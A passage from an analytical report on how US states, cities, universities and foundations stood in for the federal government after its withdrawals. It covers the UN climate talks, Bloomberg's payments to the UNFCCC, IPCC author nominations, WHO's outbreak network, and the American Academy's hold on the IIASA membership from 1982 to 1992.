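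Representative Mike Levin of California told the Associated Press that the 18 lawmakers had attended between 60 and 70 meetings so far. That averages fewer than four each if only one lawmaker went to each meeting, though presumably they often went together. The count gives some idea of their effort and of how many people were willing to meet them, but it doesn't measure whether any government changed its position.

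### What other governments made of it

Ministers from other countries were polite about the American visitors in Antalya but regretted the US government's absence. Jess Gasper Jr., the environment minister of the Marshall Islands, came closest to accepting the visitors as a partial replacement. He said that his country looked to the United States for leadership and that state and local decisions could make a major difference. Denmark's climate minister, Samira Nawa, said she was very sad that the United States had turned its back on climate action and that everyone else had to do their part.

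Ilana Seid, Palau's UN ambassador and chair of the Alliance of Small Island States, told the Associated Press that American negotiators had been very persuasive because of their country's size and power, and that without them no big country was really trying to influence decisions. State governors could not fill that role, however many attended.

Spain's environment minister, Sara Aagesen, said her government was working on climate agreements with California and Washington, presumably the state, and that the midterm results were giving Spain a lot of hope. Jean Lemire, climate envoy for the Canadian province of Quebec, thought the elections had also changed the mood among American states and cities, some of which had feared federal retribution if they did much on climate.

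The Americans at the talks mostly promised that their country would return. Newsom had said in Belém that any future Democratic president would rejoin the Paris Agreement "without hesitation". In Antalya, members of the delegation said that the country would return "with humility", and Representative Jared Huffman of California called the US chair "temporarily empty". Although Trump can veto any bill Democrats pass until January 2029, Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona said that they would soon prepare climate legislation, if only to show voters and foreign partners what a Democratic president might do.

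None of the foreign ministers' remarks shows that the delegation changed a decision. Ministers who want good relations with the next US government have good reason to be gracious to people who might serve in it, however likely they think that is.

### Would partners be right to believe it?

The argument for these visits is that a large and prominent delegation can persuade a country's partners that its exit is temporary and that it may be worth waiting for its return. Partners who think the country has left for good have less reason to keep their own commitments or to leave room for it to come back. Inslee said he had made the long trip because it was important that the world not give up on the United States.

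Holm and Fernandez claim that subnational delegations helped maintain international confidence in American climate action during Trump's first term. They offer no evidence for this, and their organisation runs such delegations. Partners who took the crowd in Bonn as a sign that the United States would return were proved right in 2021, but the country left again four years later.

Democratic governors and mayors would probably attend the talks whether or not their party was about to win a presidential election, and whether or not the next Republican president would withdraw again. So partners can learn very little about either from their attendance.

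Suppose that each presidential election is a coin toss, that every Democratic president takes part in the Paris Agreement and that no Republican does. The United States then has a 50% chance of being in the agreement after the 2028 election, and a 25% chance of being in it after both the 2028 and 2032 elections. Firmer Democratic promises can't raise these chances, because the example already assumes that every Democratic president takes part. But if one Republican president in five would also take part, the chances rise to 60% and 36%. On these assumptions, a handful of Republicans in Antalya who could speak for a real faction of their party would have been more useful than another hundred Democrats.

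The two coalitions had few Republicans to send because most of their politicians, like all 18 lawmakers, are Democrats. Representative Sean Casten of Illinois, who helped organise publicity for the congressional trip, was somewhat optimistic because Republicans had supported emissions trading and protecting the ozone layer in the past.

He spoke to reporters on 4 November, the day after the midterms, and gave no example of current Republicans who wanted to rejoin.

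Ansari acknowledged the other weakness. Speaking about Trump's first term, she told a crowd in Antalya, "We told our partners that period was an aberration". Voters then elected him again. Partners have now heard the same reassurance twice from the same party, and the first time it was wrong. John Kerry, the former secretary of state and climate envoy, thought the country could regain trust if it stayed humble, and noted that other countries with imperfect records at the talks had come back. He may well be right that partners would readmit the United States, but they still wouldn't know how long it would stay.

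The midterms were probably a better signal than the delegation, because they could easily have gone the other way. State laws are also more informative than attendance, because they put a burden on the people who pass them.

The federal government had more power to influence other countries. It had threatened to retaliate against those that agreed to a carbon pricing system for shipping, which in effect stalled the plan, TAG24 reported. In *US is (officially) gone, but not forgotten, at COP30* (Berwyn, 2025), Victor Menotti of the Global Campaign to Demand Climate Justice argued that the United States was still shaping the talks without a delegation. He gave the former diplomats some of the credit, but most of his examples were of the federal government pressing NATO countries to spend more on defence, which distracted from climate finance, and pressing allies to buy American gas.

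No survey or experiment appears to have tested how foreign officials or voters react to subnational climate commitments after a national withdrawal. In a simple experiment, researchers would tell some people in partner countries only about the withdrawal and others about the states' commitments as well, then compare the two groups' support for keeping their own country's targets. Comparing COP30 with COP31 can't answer the question, because the US midterms came between them.

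### Bloomberg's payments and the US dues

Parties' dues fund the UNFCCC secretariat's core budget, while voluntary contributions from governments and private donors go into a separate trust fund for supplementary activities. ThePrint reported that countries agreed on a core budget of €81.5 million for 2026 and 2027 and assigned the United States the largest share of the cost, 22%.

Bloomberg's foundation was already funding the secretariat before Trump took office, supporting work with cities, states and businesses from 2014 to 2016. In 2018 Congress allocated $3 million to the secretariat, down from about $7.5 million a year, and Bloomberg gave $4.5 million, the difference. Bloomberg's money was to cover some negotiation costs that Washington had formerly paid, such as travel for delegations from the poorest countries. UNFCCC's *Bloomberg Philanthropies Supports Climate Action* (2018) described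 the gift more modestly, as a complement to government funding.

| Period | Bloomberg Philanthropies | US government |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $4.5 million | $3 million allocated by Congress |
| 2017–2020 | About $15 million committed in total | Varied by year |
| 2024 | $4.5 million | About €7.3 million in dues, €3.4 million in arrears and $2.74 million in voluntary gifts |
| 2025 | Promised to cover the US share, with no sum named | About €7 million still unpaid at the end of the year |
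| 2026 | $12.05 million by 31 August | None of its €8.5 million in dues paid by 30 June |

The total for 2017–2020, from The Hill's *Bloomberg charity to cover UN funds revoked with Paris Agreement withdrawal*, is a commitment and may differ from what the foundation paid. The figures for 2024 come from Argus Media's *Bloomberg to fund UN climate body in lieu of US* (2025). The foundation gave as much in 2024, when the US government was paying in full, as it had in 2018, which suggests that its contributions do not simply replace missing US government funding.

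In January 2025 Trump ordered an end to US funding under the UNFCCC, and Bloomberg promised that his foundation and other American donors would meet the country's financial obligations, according to Climate Home News' *After Trump's pullback, Bloomberg promises to fill US funding gap*. That November, UN climate chief Simon Stiell announced that the foundation would fill the gap in the core budget, Table.Media's *UNFCCC budget* (2025) reported.

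UNFCCC's *Trust Fund for Supplementary Activities* (2026) lists the Bloomberg foundation's $12.05 million among the voluntary gifts. It is almost a third of the total and nearly twice what Germany, the next largest donor, gave. In the core budget, the UNFCCC (2026) recorded a US debt of €15.4 million on 30 June, including nearly €7 million in arrears and €8.5 million for 2026. At recent exchange rates, Bloomberg's gift was larger than a year of US dues, but it did not reduce the US debt.

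It is harder to say how much of the gift replaces American money. If the foundation would have given $4.5 million anyway, as it did in 2024, the extra $7.55 million is less than one year's dues. In UNFCCC (2026), the secretariat described its core budget for 2024 and 2025 as fully funded despite the unpaid US contribution, so other sources covered the gap, possibly including Bloomberg. The supplementary fund had received only 60% of its budget for the same two years, with some projects fully funded and others receiving nothing.

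Voluntary money is less dependable than dues because the donor decides each year whether to give, and often how the money is used. Stiell welcomed Bloomberg's promise in January 2025 but added that government funding "remains essential". Governments do not always pay on time either. China owed €9.7 million on 30 June 2026 and had paid nothing for that year, though nobody took this as a sign that it was leaving.

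A donation buys no seat, vote or right to object, and it can't make the United States a party in good standing. Bloomberg promised to help with the country's reporting as well as its dues by having states, cities and businesses track US progress. Their reports may be useful to other governments, but they don't fulfill a party's duty to report.

Once the US withdrawal from the UNFCCC takes effect in February 2027, the country will owe no new dues, leaving no US share for a foundation to cover. The secretariat will have to spread the cost among the remaining parties, find more donors or spend less. Moustafa Bayoumi of the Anwar Gargash Diplomatic Academy in Abu Dhabi told Dennehy (2026), in *Donald Trump's move to quit UN climate treaty risks funding gaps*, that he expected major gaps, although states and companies had stepped up in the past. The federal government will also have less access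 to the talks, because Article 7 allows a UN member state outside the Convention to attend only as an observer. If Washington sends officials to the next conference, they will have no vote, like the governors.

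## Joining expert panels and technical networks: the IPCC and the WHO outbreak network

A governor has little formal work to do at a UN climate conference, because the conference exists for national governments to negotiate. The IPCC and WHO's Global Outbreak Alert and Response Network (GOARN) have more use for outsiders. The IPCC needs scientists to write its assessments, and GOARN needs laboratories and epidemiologists to respond to outbreaks. Institutions can supply these people directly, because the IPCC registers universities and other organisations as observers and GOARN accepts health agencies, universities and charities as partners. Both arrangements are older than the US exits, so American institutions didn't need the rules changed.

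### How the IPCC chooses its authors

Volunteers review published studies and write the IPCC's three main reports in each cycle. The reports cover the physical science of climate change (Working Group I), its impacts and how to adapt to them (Working Group II), and how to cut emissions (Working Group III). The current cycle is the seventh. *New US Academic Alliance for the IPCC opens critical nomination access* (2025), a notice from the American Geophysical Union (AGU), describes how nominations work.

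1. On 7 March 2025 the IPCC called for nominations. It wanted coordinating lead authors, who run a chapter, lead authors, who write it, and review editors, who check that the authors have dealt with reviewers' comments.
2. Governments and observer organisations sent in names until mid-April. A scientist could have several nominators.
3. The IPCC Bureau, a committee of the panel's scientific leaders, reviewed the nominations and made the final choice, which it had done by August 2025.

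A university's nominee therefore goes before the same Bureau as a government's, and neither is sure of a place.

Scientists can also contribute without being nominated. Anyone with relevant expertise may register to review drafts, and a chapter's authors may ask a colleague to write a paragraph or a page. The authors must consider and respond to every review comment, so reviewers have some influence, but they don't decide what the chapter concludes.

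### Ten institutions take over the nominations

Until 2025 the US government published a notice inviting American scientists to apply to take part in the IPCC, chose whom to nominate, and paid for those selected to travel to meetings, as Inside Climate News' *Some US Scientists Stick with the IPCC Despite the Administration Pulling Out* (2025) explains. In February 2025, the State Department sent nobody to the IPCC's plenary in Hangzhou, China. NASA kept one of its participants at home and ended funding for a unit that supported IPCC authors, according to Axios' *Universities team up to get U.S. scientists into IPCC*.

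Ten institutions formed the US Academic Alliance for the IPCC the next month. They were Colby College, College of the Atlantic, Dickinson College, Indiana University, Princeton, Rutgers, the University of California San Diego, Washington University in St. Louis, the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution and Yale. No other American academic institution had the observer status needed to nominate anyone, according to Rutgers University's *Scientists Form Academic Alliance to Support U.S. Climate Researchers*. Observer status evidently doesn't depend on scientific standing, since three of the ten are small undergraduate colleges, and Harvard, Stanford and MIT are not among them.

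The ten offered to nominate people from anywhere in the country. Any US citizen, and anyone based at a US institution, could apply through a website that AGU hosted. The website opened to the public on 20 March and closed on 4 April. The Alliance advised applicants to apply through the US government as well, but the State Department cancelled its process.

In April 2025 the Alliance submitted 284 or 282 author nominations. AGU's *USAA-IPCC Calls for Experts* gives both figures without explaining the difference. In December 2025 the Alliance nominated another 33 people for a report on how countries should count carbon dioxide they remove from the air or capture and store. It has also nominated people for the IPCC's task group on data and for several expert workshops.

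The Alliance began ten months before Trump ordered the United States out of the IPCC in January 2026, as a substitute for a government that had already stopped taking part. The order changed little about the Alliance's work.

The next problem was paying for travel. IPCC authors are unpaid, and coordinating lead authors in the previous cycle gave up to nine months of their time. AGU and the Alliance raised money for plane tickets. Five Americans are writing a special report on cities, due in 2027, and philanthropic support has allowed them to attend meetings in person, IPCC chair Jim Skea said in Inside Climate News' *Despite Lack of Federal Support, US Scientists Continue Work*. One of the five, Kevin Gurney of Northern Arizona University, had said he would pay his own way if he had to, which is plausible for a professor with a salary because the sums are small.

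Gurney also pointed out that he had freedoms his colleagues in federal science agencies did not. The Alliance can nominate a government scientist, but the scientist's agency can presumably refuse to let them take part. Katherine Calvin was NASA's chief scientist and co-chair of Working Group III when the administration fired her from NASA in March 2025. The federal government could take away her job and her travel money, but it could not remove her from her IPCC post. The IPCC kept her as co-chair, and Skea said he saw no way she would lose the role.

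### How many Americans are writing the reports

In January 2026 the Alliance said that more than 70 US experts were serving the IPCC. Inside Climate News had earlier put the number of American authors at 46, down from 210 in the fifth cycle, which ended in 2014. The Alliance's figure is for experts and the other two are for authors, so they are not directly comparable.

The 46 are the American researchers whom the Bureau chose to write the three main reports, out of 664 authors. The Alliance's figure of 70 also includes review editors, committee members, and experts who live in the United States but aren't citizens. It isn't limited to the three main reports, so it probably includes people who wrote the cities report. The difference between 46 and 70 therefore doesn't mean that the Alliance placed two dozen more authors in the meantime.

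The comparison with 210 is less certain. Inside Climate News took both numbers from the IPCC's records but described the 210 more loosely, as US scientists working on the reports, so the older figure may include roles that the newer one leaves out. If both figures count the same roles, the number of Americans has fallen by 78%.

If Pamela McElwee is right, very little of that fall can be due to the US withdrawal. McElwee, a Rutgers professor who chairs the Alliance, said that the total number of US scientists was as high as in the sixth cycle, when the first Trump administration still ran the nominations. She has an interest in the Alliance's success and gave no number for the sixth cycle, but the IPCC's author lists are easy to check. The longer decline has other causes. For the first time, developing and emerging economies supply more than half of the authors (51%), which Skea attributed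 to many more strong contributions from countries such as China, India and Brazil. McElwee said she wasn't worried about having fewer Americans, because it had made room for others. The United States still has more authors than any other country.

If all 46 authors had come through the Alliance's website, about one in six of its nominations would have succeeded. The true rate for the main reports may be lower, because other observer organisations could also nominate Americans. Without the rate for earlier federal nominations, there is no way to tell whether the Bureau treated the universities' candidates worse than it would have treated the government's.

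On the evidence so far, the Alliance has replaced the government's nominations almost completely. It has done less to replace what federal agencies contributed, such as staff time and the support unit that NASA paid for.

### What the Alliance could not do in Addis Ababa

Only member governments make the IPCC's main decisions, in plenary sessions and by consensus where possible. In Addis Ababa in October 2026, they failed for the sixth time in a row to agree on when the three reports should appear.

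The dispute concerns the global stocktake, the Paris Agreement's five-yearly review of the world's progress. The next one ends in November 2028. European countries, small island states and many of the poorest countries want all three reports by then. India, Saudi Arabia, Russia and several others want more time, and argue that hurrying would overload government reviewers and weaken the science. *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) reports that governments had narrowed the possible timetables to four by the end of the session. Two would finish all three reports in 2028. The third would delay the report on cutting emissions until February 2029, and the fourth would delay that report and the one on adaptation until well into 2029.

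Governments couldn't agree on a budget either. India, Iraq, Syria, Burkina Faso and Tunisia opposed discussing money before settling the timetable, according to Hindustan Times' *Ahead of COP31, an impasse over when the next big climate warning*. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) reported that Skea suspended the session on 16 October and called it a "profound disappointment".

Five days later the Alliance's steering committee issued a statement thanking the authors, encouraging governments to keep working towards a timetable and to authorise a budget, and hoping that COP31 would help them reach a consensus. It could do little else because the Alliance, which had helped choose the chapter authors, had no say in when the chapters would appear or whether the authors would have money to meet.

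The authors had slightly more leverage, since nobody can publish a report that they refuse to write. Nearly 120 of the 664 signed an open letter after the suspension, according to UA.News' *IPCC scientists will continue work on reports despite deadlock*. But in it they promised to keep working, and warned that an assessment would fail in its purpose if it were published after the decisions it was meant to inform.

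Governments met again online from 1 December and agreed on a budget for 2027 early on 4 December. Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reported that they put off the timetable until a meeting in Singapore in March 2027. A French diplomatic source said that the countries opposed to a 2028 deadline had first proposed a partial budget that would have restricted the IPCC's work. La Nación's *ONU aprueba presupuesto para informes climáticos, pero mantiene disputa sobre fechas* reported that these countries gave way when they faced a coalition from five continents and China joined the majority. A university could not have played China's role. Robert Vautard, a co-chair of Working Group I, called the IPCC's cheerful announcement "misleading" because the work would continue only under very difficult conditions.

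It is uncertain whether an American delegation would have helped. Kristie Ebi, a public health researcher at the University of Washington who held a leadership role in earlier assessments, said in March 2025 that her country's absence "binds our hands" over the direction of the reports. That is true in general, but a delegation sent by this administration might well have argued for delay or a smaller budget. In that case, its absence did not harm the other American participants and may even have helped them.

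The loss of American money is easier to measure. Under Biden the United States gave the IPCC an average of $1.7 million a year, more than any other country. In October Skea said that contributions of 3.5 million Swiss francs a year put the seventh assessment at risk, and that without spending cuts they would have to rise above 5.8 million. At recent exchange rates, the old US payment would cover about three-fifths of the difference. But the panel has run deficits since 2024, when the United States was still a full participant. The 2027 budget authorizes about 10 million francs of spending but doesn't provide the money, so the IPCC will presumably have to use its reserves or find new donors.

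A foundation could afford to replace the American share of the IPCC's funding, if the IPCC would accept the money. Bloomberg's gift to the UN climate secretariat in 2026 was seven times as large as that share.

### States and a city join WHO's outbreak network

WHO set up GOARN in 2000 because poor coordination was slowing the response to outbreaks. It now has more than 360 partner institutions and has responded to over 175 emergencies in 114 countries, according to a briefing by the nonpartisan staff of Colorado's legislature (Lattof 2026, *Colorado's Involvement in National and Global Public Health Networks*). A WHO team runs it from day to day, with advice from a 21-member steering committee.

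On 23 January 2026, the day after the US government declared its exit from WHO complete, California announced that it had joined the WHO outbreak network. The Office of the Governor of California called it the first and only state in the network in *Governor Newsom meets with World Health Organization Director-General* (2026), but others soon joined.

| Place | Public announcement in 2026 | What is known of its status |
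|---|---|---|
| California | 23 January | Joined |
| Illinois | 2 February | Announced that it was joining |
| New York City | 5 February | Announced that it was joining |
| New York State | 10 February | Joined |
| Colorado | 13 February, as an intention | GOARN accepted it in March |
| Wisconsin | 17 February, as an intention | Admission unconfirmed |
| Washington State | 1 April | Announced that it was joining |
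| Hawaii | 8 April | GOARN notified it on 19 March |

*WHO Welcomes US States to its Global Disease Outbreaks Network* (Cullinan, 2026) gives the dates for Illinois and the two New York members. Wisconsin's membership is uncertain. In *Gov. Evers Announces Wisconsin to Join Growing Coalition of States* (Office of Governor Tony Evers, 2026), the governor promised to act in the coming weeks. *Washington joins the World Health Organization’s Global Outbreak Alert and Response Network* (Office of the Governor of Washington) omits Wisconsin from its list of earlier members, but it also omits New York State, which had certainly announced its membership by then.

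The partner in GOARN is usually the state's health department, although governors often say that the state has joined. Joining is quick and cheap. Colorado was accepted about six weeks after announcing that it intended to join, and the state pays nothing, according to Denver7's *Colorado accepted into WHO response network to stay ahead of infectious diseases*.

### What the health departments receive

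Someone at California's Department of Public Health now joins a weekly 5 a.m. call about health emergencies around the world, which federal officials used to take part in. According to Michigan Public's *As the U.S. bids adieu to the World Health Organization* (2026), an NPR report, the department also gets regular outbreak updates, training, and access to Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources, a WHO platform that continually scans public sources for signs of disease.

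Early warning would help a state prepare its laboratories and watch for sick travellers. Governor Jared Polis of Colorado gave the example of bird flu, which has infected several people in his state but has not spread between people there. He wanted to know at once if the virus mutated anywhere else.

Partners are also supposed to contribute. New York State has offered the services of its Wadsworth Center, a laboratory that does genomic sequencing and tests for drug resistance. Hawaii, which has experience running public health across long distances, has offered to help other Pacific islands. Colorado can't send people to outbreaks abroad but could give technical advice. None of these offers matches what the federal government could send, but GOARN's missions are often small. In its Western Pacific region, partners supported nine experts on six missions in roughly the first eight months of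 2026, including responses to measles outbreaks in Viet Nam and an HIV outbreak in Fiji, according to WHO's *Closing health workforce gaps for emergency response* (2026). At that scale, one or two epidemiologists from a state health department would be a useful addition.

Illinois described the benefits of joining GOARN as "WHO membership resources", which is misleading because no US state can become a member of WHO or vote in its assembly. WHO also limits many of its meetings to national governments. GOARN partners have some influence over the network's work plan, but none over WHO's budget or pandemic rules.

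A state also can't assume a national government's rights and duties under the International Health Regulations, the legal framework for outbreaks that could cross borders. Joining GOARN doesn't oblige California to report an outbreak to other countries or entitle it to their reports. The platform its officials can now use scans open sources, so it may not include what a government tells WHO in confidence.

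It is unclear whether Illinois can even ask the network for help. The Illinois Department of Public Health's *Illinois Joins the World Health Organization’s Global Outbreak Alert and Response Network* (2026) lists extra support during major emergencies among the benefits of joining. But WHO says that GOARN's experts go where WHO member states request them, and Illinois isn't a member state. A request from the federal government might count, because WHO still regards the United States as a member, but this administration might not make one.

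### What the federal government does instead

The federal government stopped participating in GOARN after its withdrawal, according to Lattof. In early 2026 the State Department told NPR that the United States would not take part in "regular WHO-led or managed events". The word "regular" allows for contact in an emergency, but the department didn't promise any.

The administration's alternative is to make agreements with individual countries, which would receive American health aid in return for immediate information about outbreaks. By February 2026 it had signed memorandums with 16 countries, all in Africa, but had turned none into a full agreement. Cullinan points out that a European Commission study rated Latin America at highest risk of the diseases that WHO considers most likely to cause epidemics, with Oceania second, and that the virus that causes COVID-19 came from China, an unlikely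 partner for such a deal.

Brett Schaefer, a conservative at the American Enterprise Institute, thought the United States should leave WHO but continue to use its open-source platform, which would be very difficult to rebuild elsewhere. He said California's decision to join GOARN might be a publicity stunt by Newsom. Other experts saw both a political statement and a practical benefit in the states' actions, according to *What's behind US states joining WHO's outbreak response system* (Ravelo, 2026).

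Gavin Yamey of Duke University approved of the states' decision but worried that it would divide the country, with better outbreak information in some states than in others. All the governors who joined or said they would were Democrats, so the division would largely follow party lines. California has said it hopes to work with states that stay out. The Governors Public Health Alliance, which 15 governors founded in October 2025, has also arranged for its members to use an open-source surveillance system at Boston University that doesn't involve WHO. But most of the states in GOARN also belong to this alliance, so it does little for the rest of the country.

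The states' announcements describe what officials expected from GOARN membership, not how much it helps in an actual outbreak. They date from the first days or weeks of membership, when California was still being trained to use the platform. Better evidence would come from the records of a particular outbreak, such as when each state health department first learned of it and from whom. If departments inside GOARN heard days earlier than those outside and used the time to test travellers or order supplies, the early morning calls would have been worthwhile. If everyone heard at about the same time through the news or the CDC, the benefit would be mostly in training and contacts.

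## Moving a national membership to a private academy: IIASA from 1982 to 1992

At the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), a research institute in Laxenburg, near Vienna, a private academy can hold a country's full membership, including its vote. By contrast, universities can nominate IPCC authors and state health departments can join WHO's outbreak calls, but they can't vote in either organisation. Each country takes part in IIASA through a national member organisation, often its academy of sciences, which owes the dues and has a say in how the institute is run. When the Reagan administration ended its support for IIASA in 1982, one American academy took over the US membership from another and held it for twenty years.

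### Why the members were not governments

President Lyndon Johnson proposed the institute in 1966 to build ties with the Soviet bloc. Researchers from both sides would study problems that all advanced economies had, such as pollution, traffic and health care. McDonald (1998), in *Scientific Cooperation as a Bridge Across the Cold War Divide*, tells the institute's history from American documents and interviews with many of the people involved. He worked at IIASA and considers it a success, but he also reports many of its failures.

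East Germany was the hardest problem in the negotiations. The Soviet Union wanted it included, but the United States did not recognise it. Neither Washington nor Bonn would sign an agreement between governments if an East German organisation was among the founders. A non-governmental charter allowed academies and similar bodies to sign instead. It also kept the Soviet Foreign Ministry largely out of the talks, which gave the Soviet negotiator, Jermen Gvishiani, more freedom. Twelve organisations founded IIASA in London in October 1972. McDonald gives no sign that anyone wanted the non-governmental charter as protection in case Washington later changed its mind.

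Governments still provided most of the money. The founders had agreed that the American and Soviet members would each owe a third of the dues and the other ten would split the rest. The National Academy of Sciences (NAS), a private body that advises the US government, held the American membership, and the National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that funds research, paid for it.

Membership had practical value for American scientists. The charter reserved two-thirds of research posts for people from member countries and guaranteed that at least one of each member's nominees would be selected. Without U.S. membership, Americans would have had to compete for the remaining third. The founders also gave East and West an effective veto in the governing council, though the council nearly always decided by consensus.

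### How the membership changed hands

In 1981 the Reagan administration proposed halving the NSF's funding for international programmes, and the NSF chose to drop IIASA. It said that other programmes had priority, that the Soviets offered too little in return, and that the research was poor. Several western European governments and several hundred American scientists objected, and Congress restored the money for 1982. The administration removed it again from the next budget, this time also citing national security. In 1981 a British magazine had accused IIASA's Soviet secretary of spying. He denied it but resigned to spare the institute further damage. Congress rejected the first three reasons and left the judgement on security to the president, though it doubted that the facts supported the concern.

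After reviewing classified documents, the NAS told the White House in March 1982 that it thought it should stay in IIASA. George Keyworth, the president's science adviser, replied on 20 March that the government reaffirmed its "complete withdrawal of support". He cited Soviet abuse of the institute and martial law in Poland, and suggested that the academy give IIASA notice soon.

Although Keyworth phrased this as a suggestion and the NAS was a private body, the NAS complied and announced that it would leave IIASA at the end of the year. Without the NSF, it presumably had no ready way to pay dues of $1.92 million. The rule that members need not be governments was not enough to keep the United States in IIASA, but it allowed another American institution to replace the NAS without the government's signature. Supporters of the institute had already begun to organise.

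1. In December 1981 they formed the IIASA-US Planning Group. Its chairman was Charles Maechling of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, who had been the NAS's lawyer in the original negotiations. Two former IIASA directors and the staff director of a congressional subcommittee also joined. At first the group tried to save the federal funding.
2. In April 1982, after Keyworth's letter, it began to look for a new member organisation and private money instead. The administration and the NAS both promised neutrality: they would neither support the effort nor oppose it. IIASA's council held an emergency session to reaffirm its support for the institute.
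3. Howard Raiffa, a Harvard professor and IIASA's first director, approached the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, a learned society in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Its council voted that summer to take on the membership.
4. The councils of the NAS, the American Academy and IIASA then passed parallel resolutions, and the transfer took effect on 1 January 1983.

The transfer took a little over nine months from Keyworth's letter, and the United States had a member throughout. The Planning Group disbanded, and most of its members joined a new US committee within the American Academy.

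The administration's promise of neutrality probably made the transfer much easier. Foundations and companies might have been much less willing to give if the administration had campaigned against it. The administration had already stopped the funding and made its protest over Poland, so it had little to lose by letting a private academy continue the membership. Even in its resolution to leave, the NAS council expressed the hope that American scientists could go on taking part.

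### Raising the dues privately

For 1983 the American Academy raised $1.15 million, or 57% of the dues it owed. The Soviet member also fell short, because it paid $1.92 million, the same as in 1982, after IIASA had increased its dues by 6% to keep up with Austrian inflation. It never paid the annual increases, and by 1986, when full dues were about $2.35 million, it was 18% short.

The American Academy raised its money from large private foundations and from companies that had been supporting industrial research at IIASA since 1979. McDonald says no other national member has ever raised enough private money to survive a complete loss of government funding. He gives much of the credit to American foundations with suitable programmes, expertise and money.

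IIASA's council also had to be lenient. The American Academy agreed to be billed for full dues, but it told the council each year how much it expected to raise. The council could therefore keep the official American dues at their old level and accept much less.

British supporters tried the same substitution and failed. In a telegram of May 1982, the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, gave two reasons for leaving: the US government's decision and a "lack of intellectual merit" in IIASA's research plan. It later took back the second. The Fellowship of Engineering agreed to replace the Royal Society if it could find the money, but it couldn't, and British membership ended. Britain had a willing successor and the same membership rule as the United States, so money appears to explain the different outcome.

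Meadows (1987), an American environmental scientist who had worked with colleagues at IIASA, wrote in a newspaper column that Reagan had persuaded Margaret Thatcher to end British participation. McDonald does not mention this. If it is true, the British government was not neutral, and the Fellowship of Engineering had a harder task than the American Academy.

The Soviet Union almost left too. Officials in Moscow saw little reason to pay when the US government did not, and in 1982 senior officials decided to withdraw. Gvishiani gathered Communist Party secretaries to lobby his new superior, Guri Marchuk. Marchuk hesitated, but then persuaded Yuri Andropov to keep the country in IIASA. Andropov was head of the KGB at the time and would become Soviet leader that November.

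Under the founding formula, IIASA would have lost two-thirds of its dues if both superpowers had left. Marchuk probably could not have won that argument for an East-West institute with no American member. McDonald does not say how much the American rescue influenced the Soviet decision, but the Planning Group may have mattered most through its effect on that decision.

### Seven years without full federal support

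In early 1984, the American Academy asked the government to resume its funding. In September, Secretary of State George Shultz replied that agencies could support individual IIASA projects after a case-by-case review for consistency with US science policy and national security. Congress included money for such projects in the NSF's 1986 budget. The Academy applied for $500,000 for six projects in October 1985, and the National Security Council rejected the application in March 1987.

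According to Meadows, John Poindexter, Reagan's national security adviser, had not acted on the matter for nearly a year before he was dismissed. She wrote that the White House gave no security reason for the veto, and she concluded that the veto was ideological. She was a committed supporter, but McDonald doesn't report a specific security objection to the six projects either.

Later applications succeeded, though each took 14 to 15 months because it needed security clearance as well as the NSF's usual scientific review. Since dues were owed every year, the Academy would have had to apply for the next year's money before it knew whether it would get the current year's. The NSF provided $455,000 in fiscal year 1987, $550,000 in 1988 and $845,000 in 1989, each less than half of the 1982 dues.

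The NSF also restricted its money to particular projects it had approved, whereas other members paid into a common budget. Some members also wanted to pay less and choose which projects to fund. Most of the eastern European members cut their hard-currency payments in proportion to the American shortfall. By 1987 the US member was paying about half of what it owed, and the council, urged by the Canadian senator Michael Kirby, rewrote the schedule of dues to match what members actually paid. French support also declined for years, until the council ended France's membership in 1993.

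The American Academy thus kept the US seat and vote, but it did not preserve the budget that the US government had helped to sustain. If the United States had left entirely, the loss would have been larger, and the other members might have had even less reason to pay.

American and Soviet researchers continued to work in the same building. James Vaupel, an American demographer, and Anatoli Yashin, a Russian mathematician, met there in 1981 and wrote at least 13 papers together at the institute. From 1986 a United Nations commission used an IIASA computer model of acid rain as its main scientific support for negotiations on air pollution that crosses European borders. But McDonald found little evidence that the better understanding between individual researchers systematically influenced policy in any member country. This was the case with or without government support, so it can't be attributed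 to the change of academy.

### The ultimatum and the Bush decision

By early 1989 the American Academy and the IIASA council were losing patience with the US government. The Academy asked the new administration of George H. W. Bush for a high-level review and set a deadline. If the government didn't decide by the end of the year to restore full dues, the Academy would give IIASA notice that it was leaving.

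In May Harvey Brooks of Harvard, who chaired the Academy's US committee, sent the request to Secretary of State James Baker. Baker's deputy, Lawrence Eagleburger, refused it in August, writing that the policy had not changed. The committee then turned to other offices in the State Department, the White House and Congress. By the end of October the National Security Council was leading a review by several agencies, and in late November officials concluded that there was no longer a security reason to stay out. On 28 December D. Allan Bromley, Bush's science adviser, called Brooks to say that the president was determined to take part and to try to find the money.

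The government returned as the main source of funds for the IIASA membership, which the American Academy still held and the government had never held itself. At first it refused to pay anything called dues, and offered to fund research on global environmental change and on the economies that were leaving central planning. Brooks could not commit the Academy to continued membership until May 1990, after the two sides had worked out enough of the details. *International Institute of Applied Systems Analysis*, the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' short history of its role, dates the return to full federal funding to 1992.

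According to the same history, the Academy raised private money for a decade, but this omits the NSF's project grants from 1987 onwards. Those grants matter when judging how long a private substitute can last, because American donors funded the membership by themselves for about four years and then shared the cost with a government that still did not fully support it.

Federal funding gave the government influence over the Academy's work. In 1991 the NSF gave the Academy $230,860 to run its IIASA committee. Under the award, which is recorded in the grant database Grantome, one of the committee's main purposes was to ensure that IIASA's research was consistent with the interests of American science and the US government. The committee's new chairman, Robert White, was president of the National Academy of Engineering and a Washington insider. He took the job only after Bromley assured him that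 funding would not be a problem.

McDonald attributes the Bush decision to a new White House interest in climate research, the Academy's lobbying, and a decline in security concerns. Bromley cited the climate interest and the reduced security concerns when McDonald interviewed him. Bromley, as a senior official, might prefer to credit policy over lobbying, and McDonald, a historian who worked at IIASA, might be inclined to credit its supporters, so the order of events is a better guide to the causes than either account.

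The interest in climate came late. On 6 and 7 November 1989, more than 60 countries met at Noordwijk in the Netherlands, and most supported targets for cutting greenhouse gases. The United States argued that too little was known about how to make the cuts and what they would cost. Bromley reported that no effective international body existed to find out, and Bush told him to create one. Officials soon proposed three regional research centres and seriously considered adapting IIASA for Europe and Africa instead of building a new centre. They had begun to think about such centres before Noordwijk, but by then the National Security Council was already reviewing IIASA and the Academy's request had been pending for months.

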